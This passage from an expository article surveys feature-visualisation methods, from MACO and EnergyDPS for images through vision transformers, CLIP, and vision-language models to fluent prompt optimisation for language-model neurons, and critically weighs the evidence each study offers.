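Newer methods try to keep optimised images closer to real ones. MACO, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, treats an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) explains that MACO holds the strength of each wave constant and changes only its phase, which determines where the crests fall. Because the fine waves can't grow, fine static can't take over the image. The paper also says that this keeps the image within the distribution of natural images. That claim is too strong, because waves with the same strengths but random phases would produce a cloudy blur that doesn't look like a photograph.

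VITAL constrains the activations instead of the waves, so it more directly addresses the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found. Their similarity test would therefore be a good way to judge it.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that searching for a peak is itself the problem, because the image with the highest activation may be nothing like the images that usually activate a feature. Their method, EnergyDPS, draws samples from real-looking images and favours those with higher activations. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of an image *x* among natural images and *s*(*x*) is now the feature's activation, the method aims to draw images with probability

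$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where β sets how strongly activation counts. A made-up example with three kinds of image shows the effect:

| Kind of image | Activation | Share of natural images | Share when β = 1 | Share when β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature absent | 0 | 90% | 51% | 3% |
| Ordinary example | 2 | 9.9% | 41% | 19% |
| Extreme example | 5 | 0.1% | 8% | 78% |

Activation maximisation always pushes towards the extreme example. With β = 1, most images that contain the feature are ordinary. As β grows, the method becomes more like maximisation.

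EnergyDPS gets its idea of a natural image from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. Its makers tested it on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a recent vision network, against MACO and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce strongly activating pictures. They tuned the methods to reach similar activations. Four people and two AI models, without knowing which method had made which images, then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images shared a concept:

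| Method | People | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

A full point on a four-point scale is a large improvement, but there were only four human raters. The comparison left out VITAL, and the raters didn't score photographs, which had beaten optimised images in the earlier experiments.

The ratings also measure clarity, not accuracy. A diffusion model makes recognisable pictures whatever the feature is, so much of a picture's clarity may come from the generator. In an experiment in the same paper, the researchers also steered EnergyDPS towards a text prompt. The content of the pictures changed completely, while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different pictures can therefore excite a feature about equally, and something other than the feature determines which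 one appears. The researchers warn that their method may miss things that matter to the network but don't look natural.

A better score would be based on how well people can predict what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, measures an explanation's usefulness by how much more often people predict correctly when they have it. In the test with covered photographs, optimised images raised the share of correct predictions by about 7 percentage points, and photographs raised it by about the same amount. A similar test of EnergyDPS would show whether its clearer pictures also help people understand the network.

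### Warning signs and the check for each

Some of the checks are already common in work on single units. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) includes optimised images from a network with random weights, to make sure that the patterns in its other images come from training. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares optimised images for concepts such as "boat" and "horse" with the real images that match each concept best, and finds similar patterns in both. For Deep Dream, the main warning signs and checks are these:

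| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| The pattern is simple, such as a spiral, a grid or an eye-like circle | Run the same settings on a copy of the network with random weights |
| The pattern resembles something in the starting photograph | Start from noise and from unrelated photographs |
| Someone adjusted the settings until the picture looked good | Fix the settings, then repeat the runs with one setting changed at a time |
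| The method uses a guide image, an image generator or a reward for variety | Repeat without it and count only what still appears |
| Only a few striking pictures are available | Ask for every picture from a list of random seeds chosen in advance |
| Viewers describe the picture differently | Have people label it without knowing its origin, and measure how far they agree beyond chance |
| The layer's activations are far above those for any photograph | Compare the dream with photographs of the same thing, layer by layer, using rank correlation |
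| The pattern is missing from the photographs that activate the layer most | Search a larger and more varied collection; if it is still missing, treat the pattern as a possible product of the optimisation |
| The pattern usually appears together with something else, as eyes do with faces | Cover each part separately in real photographs and measure how far the layer's activation falls |
| Someone concludes that the network relies on the pattern for its answers | Remove the channels or the direction behind the pattern and count the errors |
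| Someone takes a missing pattern as proof that the network can't detect it | Show the network photographs that contain it and look for channels that respond |
| The network's maker would benefit from a reassuring picture | Test the network's answers on photographs that the maker didn't choose |

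## Using the method on transformers, image-text models and language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks trained to pick one class from a fixed list. Most newer networks have a different architecture, a different training task, or both. Gradient ascent still works on networks that take images, though the choice of which activations to maximise matters more. Language models take words, which can't change by small amounts, so they need a different kind of search.

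### Patches, tokens and where to look

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. In a common version, ViT-B16, each patch is 16 pixels wide, so a standard image gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Deep Dream's default layer in GoogLeNet has the same 14 by 14 grid. The transformer computes its final answer from an extra token, called the class token.

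The tokens pass through 12 blocks. In each block, every token first gets a query, a key and a value, and collects the values of the tokens whose keys best match its query. A feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, and shrinks the result back to 768.

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) chose one position in these lists, the counterpart of a channel, and maximised the sum of its values across all patches. Queries, keys and values produced mostly high-frequency patterns, which looked much the same for early and late blocks. The 3,072 numbers after the GELU produced readable images. They suspect that too many features share the 768 numbers, while the wider layer can represent them separately.

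Sharing alone shouldn't affect a whole-layer dream, because the sum of squares doesn't depend on how features line up with single numbers. But the choice of activations matters for two other reasons. First, transformers regularly rescale each token so that its numbers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The squares of 768 such numbers always add up to 768, so an objective computed from them is the same for every image and its gradient is zero. A program that normalises its steps would then amplify rounding errors into noise. Second, the tokens passed between blocks can contain large negative numbers, which maximising the squares would push further down. After the GELU in the feed-forward layer, no number is below −0.17, so a negative number adds at most 0.015 to the objective, while an activation of 2 adds 2. The feed-forward layer is therefore the sensible target for a whole-layer dream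 too.

Ghiasi and colleagues started from noise and took 400 steps, with jitter of up to 32 pixels, random colour shifts, added noise and a penalty on total variation. Octaves are less convenient in a standard vision transformer than in GoogLeNet, because the transformer has learned a position code for each of its 196 patches. Larger images require stretching these codes or processing the image in tiles.

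The last block is a poor target for finding where in an image a feature occurs. In earlier blocks, a feature's activations correspond to locations in the image. One feature in the fifth block, for example, responded to the gravel under a lizard but not to the lizard. In the last block, the tokens mix information from across the image. When the researchers applied the final classifier to a single patch's token instead of the class token, it was still right 76% of the time on average, compared with 84% normally.

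The images from 38 models showed the familiar progression from textures to parts to objects. They also had better backgrounds than images from convolutional networks, which led to a test on photographs with the main object masked. ViT-B16 had the right class among its top five predictions for about 32% of the photographs, compared with 19% for the convolutional ResNet-50. The masks were rectangular, so they fit the objects only roughly.

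Later work has both extended the method and moved away from it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* applies one procedure to convolutional networks and vision transformers, including their middle layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead had people use patches of real images to label 6,600 features in three vision transformers. In a blind comparison, people found features from sparse autoencoders easier to interpret than raw neurons. This result fits poorly with Cammarata's view that neurons are already clean, though it may depend on which of a block's activations count as neurons.

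### Units that respond to pictures and words

CLIP, released in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training makes a picture's embedding more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. It doesn't use a list of classes, in which one kind of object could be overrepresented.

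Goh, Olah and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). One unit responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and pictures of the word "spider". By contrast, a GoogLeNet unit for people's faces barely responds to drawings of faces or to text. Other CLIP units respond to emotions, regions, brands or art styles. The researchers checked 50 units using optimised images, photographs and pictures of English words, and judged 76% of them interpretable (95% confidence interval 64 to 88%).

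The units reflect what people write about online. Whether a person gets a unit is partly chance, but it also seems to depend on how often they appear in the data and how strongly others react to them. Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every CLIP model, and the data dated from 2019.

CLIP also has dog units. When the researchers built a simple ImageNet classifier from CLIP's units, using about three per class, one dog unit counted as evidence for the Siberian husky, the papillon and the border collie. A network can therefore develop dog units without being trained on labels for 118 breeds, although CLIP's training captions do mention dogs and sometimes their breeds. Nobody seems to have published a count of CLIP's dog units, and their existence doesn't show that dogs would fill a whole-layer dream.

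Ghiasi and colleagues compared vision transformers trained on captions with others trained on class labels. Only the caption-trained ones had features for broad themes. The optimised image for one feature resembled skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated it included bloody weapons and zombies. For another, the optimised image showed a disco ball, and the photographs showed loudspeakers and a record player. For a third, the optimised image showed a crowd of people, but the photographs showed many copies of various objects. Someone who saw only the optimised image would have thought the feature detected crowds.

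These results support a broader version of the training-data explanation, in which the list of ImageNet classes is only one way a training task can shape what a network responds to. Training on captions favours features that help match images to captions, including those for names, moods and written words.

Studying single units also misses some of what CLIP has learned. OpenAI, which built CLIP, reports finding no San Francisco unit, although the model can often tell that a photograph shows the city. The information may lie along a direction that combines many units. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also reports that images are harder to make for the largest CLIP models, for unknown reasons, and introduces a variant of the method that steers the image towards a theme such as faces or text. The theme comes from example pictures, so its appearance in the result is not evidence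 about the unit.

### Making an image from a caption

One can also start from a caption and search for an image that CLIP matches with it. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, began with noise and maximised

$$\cos\big(V(A(x)),\,T(p)\big)$$

together with a regulariser. Here *T*(*p*) is the embedding of the caption *p*, *V* is the image network and *A* is a random alteration of the image *x*. They started at 64 by 64 pixels and later enlarged the image to 128 and then 224.

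The caption serves the same purpose as "dumbbell" did in Google's pictures, so the informative details are those the caption doesn't mention. Of 100 images generated from the caption "A successful student in university", another CLIP model classified 98 as showing a man. When the caption specified the student's gender, more than 99% of the images matched it. The classifier may share the first model's bias and label unclear figures as men, so human labellers would make this result more convincing.

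Some harmless captions, including "A beautiful landscape", produced images that a safety filter flagged as sexual. The filter flagged 94 of the 100 images made from one actress's name. It flagged notably fewer images from a model trained on the LAION-2B dataset, but more from one trained on LAION-400M, in which other researchers had found explicit pictures. This is decent evidence that the training pictures affect the results. Kazemi and colleagues caution that these faults may not appear when people use CLIP normally, without generating images from it.

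Plain gradient ascent on CLIP usually gives noise. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, avoid this by building the image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from 1×1 to 224×224, and optimising them all at once:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r U_r P_r\Big)$$

*P<sub>r</sub>* is the layer with *r* by *r* pixels, *U<sub>r</sub>* enlarges it to full size, and tanh keeps the pixel values within range. Unlike octaves, which run one after another, the multi-resolution sum works with a fixed input size. With random shifts, added noise and three CLIP models, 100 steps were enough to produce recognisable volcanoes and city scenes. Without the sum, the other techniques produced some structure but no coherent picture.

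Fort and Whitaker conclude that networks trained only to match or classify images contain a good deal of knowledge about how to generate them. They argue this partly on the grounds that the power of the patterns in their images falls with the square of the frequency, as it does in natural images. But the method may cause this, because a coarse pattern fits into many of the layers and a fine one into only a few. If enlarging simply repeats pixels, one step changes a pattern 10 cells across by about 5,000 times its gradient, and a pattern 20 cells across by about 2,300 times. Doubling the frequency therefore roughly halves the strength of the pattern and quarters its power, even if the network responds equally to both. The recognisable volcano is better evidence, because the sum of layers contains nothing about volcanoes.

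Their images come from CLIP's final embedding, and they leave the middle layers to future work. They had to subtract the score for "Optical Character Recognition", because the caption otherwise tended to appear as text in the picture. A few CLIP models gave particularly poor images for no obvious reason, so a bad picture doesn't show that a model lacks the concept.

### Inside a vision-language model

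The most direct recent descendant of Deep Dream is the method in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* by Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026). They used Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images through a separate vision network. For a word such as "Jupiter", they recorded the activations in one layer and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Starting from a grey image, they then used the multi-resolution method to make the image's activations in that layer point in the same direction as this difference.

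They did this for more than 100 concepts at seven of the model's 34 layers, and asked GPT-5 what each picture showed, giving the category as a hint. At the first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities and over 70% of the seasons. The seasons result is less impressive because there are only four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-5 recognised almost none of the famous people or nationalities, and without the hint it reliably recognised only animals. Many of the pictures GPT-5 recognised would not be easy for a person to recognise.

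The first layer here belongs to the language model, so the picture has already passed through a complete vision network. The finding is about how early the language model treats a picture and a word alike, not about early vision. Some pictures contained writing that described the concept, and this also began at the first layer.

Recognition dropped sharply at layers 15 and 20, where the activations for the words "apple" and "orange" were closer to those for white noise than to those for photographs of the fruit. Another model, InternVL 3 8B, showed no such drop. Wybitul and colleagues stress that a recognisable picture shows that word and image match, but an unrecognisable one may only mean that the optimisation failed.

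### Networks trained without labels

Self-supervised networks learn from pictures alone, so they could help separate the effect of ImageNet's photographs from that of its labels. One such method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping, recolouring and blurring it. The network has to find each copy's partner among the other copies in the batch.

This task may still favour dog features. In a batch of 256 ImageNet photographs, about 30 would show dogs. A network that recognised dogs but couldn't tell them apart would have to choose among 59 copies instead of 511. Recognising a dog would therefore provide 3.1 of the 9 bits needed to pick the right copy, and telling the dogs apart would provide the other 5.9. The split is similar for breed labels. However, the network could tell the dogs apart by background or pose instead of fur. If its dreams were full of dogs, that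 would show that breed labels aren't necessary to produce such dreams, but the need for fine distinctions could still be part of the explanation.

The closest published test is a small one in *On the Memorization Properties of Contrastive Learning* (Sadrtdinov, Chirkova and Lobacheva, 2021). It compared optimised images from networks trained with SimCLR and with labels on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. The images looked similar, but a horse's head was visible only in those from the network trained with labels. A single difference in images this small is weak evidence about dogs in ImageNet.

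*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) offers indirect evidence from larger networks. It compares DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's classes, and tests how well single numbers in their activations separate a group of photographs from others. The score is the chance that a photograph from the group has a higher value than one from outside it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

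| Group | ImageNet classes | Best single number, DINOv2 | Best single number, trained on classes | Numbers above 0.70 in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 118 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0 and 8 |
| Birds | 38 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 1 and 8 |
| Primates | 18 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 30 and 107 |
| Vehicles | 33 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 and 3 |

Of the 12 groups tested, dogs gained the most from training with labels, as we would expect if breed labels strengthen dog features. But DINOv2 also learned from different photographs, and the test doesn't count features for single breeds, because they would be rather bad at separating dogs as a whole.

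*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is closer to Deep Dream. It finds features shared by DINOv2, SigLIP (which was trained on captions) and an ImageNet classifier, and uses activation maximisation to visualise the same feature in each. This method can compare how the three networks represent dogs, but it can't show whether dogs are over-represented in one of them. Testing that would require whole-layer dreams from networks trained on the same photographs with and without labels, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

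### Why gradient ascent fails on words

A language model also turns its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a fixed embedding. One can change an embedding by following its gradient, but the result usually won't match any token's embedding.

Suppose an embedding is a single number *e*, the vocabulary has three tokens at 0, 1 and 3, and a neuron's activation is 1 − 2|*e* − 2|, or zero if that is negative. Gradient ascent from 1.6 climbs to 2, where the activation is 1, but the nearest tokens, at 1 and 3, both give zero. A 2018 attempt to apply Deep Dream to the language model BERT ran into this problem.

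Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, solved it by using the gradient only to suggest words to try. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, also rewards readable text, because the prompt that excites a neuron most is usually gibberish. For a prompt *t* of *n* tokens, it maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

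where *f* is the activation, *p* is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it, and λ sets how much readability counts. The program works as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. Back-propagate the objective to the input of each prompt. This estimates, for every position, how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the objective there.
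3. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
4. Make 32 new prompts from each old one, each time replacing one token with a promising one.
5. Run all 256 new prompts through the model. For each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10, keep the best prompt.
6. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, drop all the prompts but one, which helps the search to leave dead ends.

Step 5 is necessary because the gradient is accurate only for small changes, and swapping a word is a large one. With several values of λ, the researcher doesn't have to guess how much readability to demand. For example, the group looked for prompts that Pythia-12B, an open language model, would continue with "dog", and banned the word itself from the prompts. One result was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your". Another was a jumble of code and brackets that favoured "dog" much more strongly.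 The jumble scores higher when λ is 0.1 (3.6 against 0.5), but the readable prompt scores higher when λ is 1 (−3.5 against −5.2).

### What the prompts showed

The best-studied target was a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search also found the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". It found combinations such as "ie example, if" too, which seem to excite the neuron by including several triggers at once and would be very hard to find in ordinary text. Among equally readable prompts, the search reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of training text.

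These prompts make the neuron look more specific than it is. It responds mainly to examples only at activations above 5, and many unrelated prompts bring it up to that level. The search is also unreliable. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs from different random prompts. Thompson and colleagues found high activations for a neuron in layer 3, but no clear meaning.

They also tried 50 random directions in each of seven layers. Without a limit on readability, their search reached higher values than a scan of 100 million tokens of real text. When they allowed only reasonably readable prompts, the scan did slightly better. Dreaming with text is therefore mainly useful for finding unusual inputs, much as optimised images can reveal causes that are missing from a collection of photographs.

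### Whole layers and current models

Thompson and colleagues maximised single neurons, directions and the scores of single output words, but never a whole layer. *ContextBench* (2025), which tests how well newer methods generate fluent text that activates a chosen target, uses 205 single features from sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B and a Llama model. No one seems to have published an attempt to maximise a whole layer of a language model as Deep Dream does.

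The search could maximise a whole layer's activation, since *f* can be any quantity with a gradient, including half the sum of a feed-forward layer's squared activations. Differences in scale between neurons could distort the result, as they can between channels. The method would also need many runs and a fixed way of labelling the prompts, as it does with images.

Published work on current large models makes very little use of Deep Dream and related methods. Wybitul and colleagues note that most interpretability methods search existing data for the examples that activate a feature most. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls this the most straightforward way to explain a language model's features. Some researchers then cut the texts they find down to the words that keep the activation high.

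One reason is computing time. Zhou and colleagues, who developed EnergyDPS, write that activation maximisation needs less computing than searching a dataset. That is true for a few features, but one scan of a dataset can cover thousands. One run of the text search takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. Giving each of the 20,480 feed-forward neurons in one layer of Pythia-12B the 60 runs that the "example" neuron had would take nearly eight years on that processor. Maximising the whole layer's activation would avoid most of this computing, since it needs only one set of runs per layer. But the search also needs the model's weights to compute gradients, so if the weights are secret, only the company that owns the model can run it.
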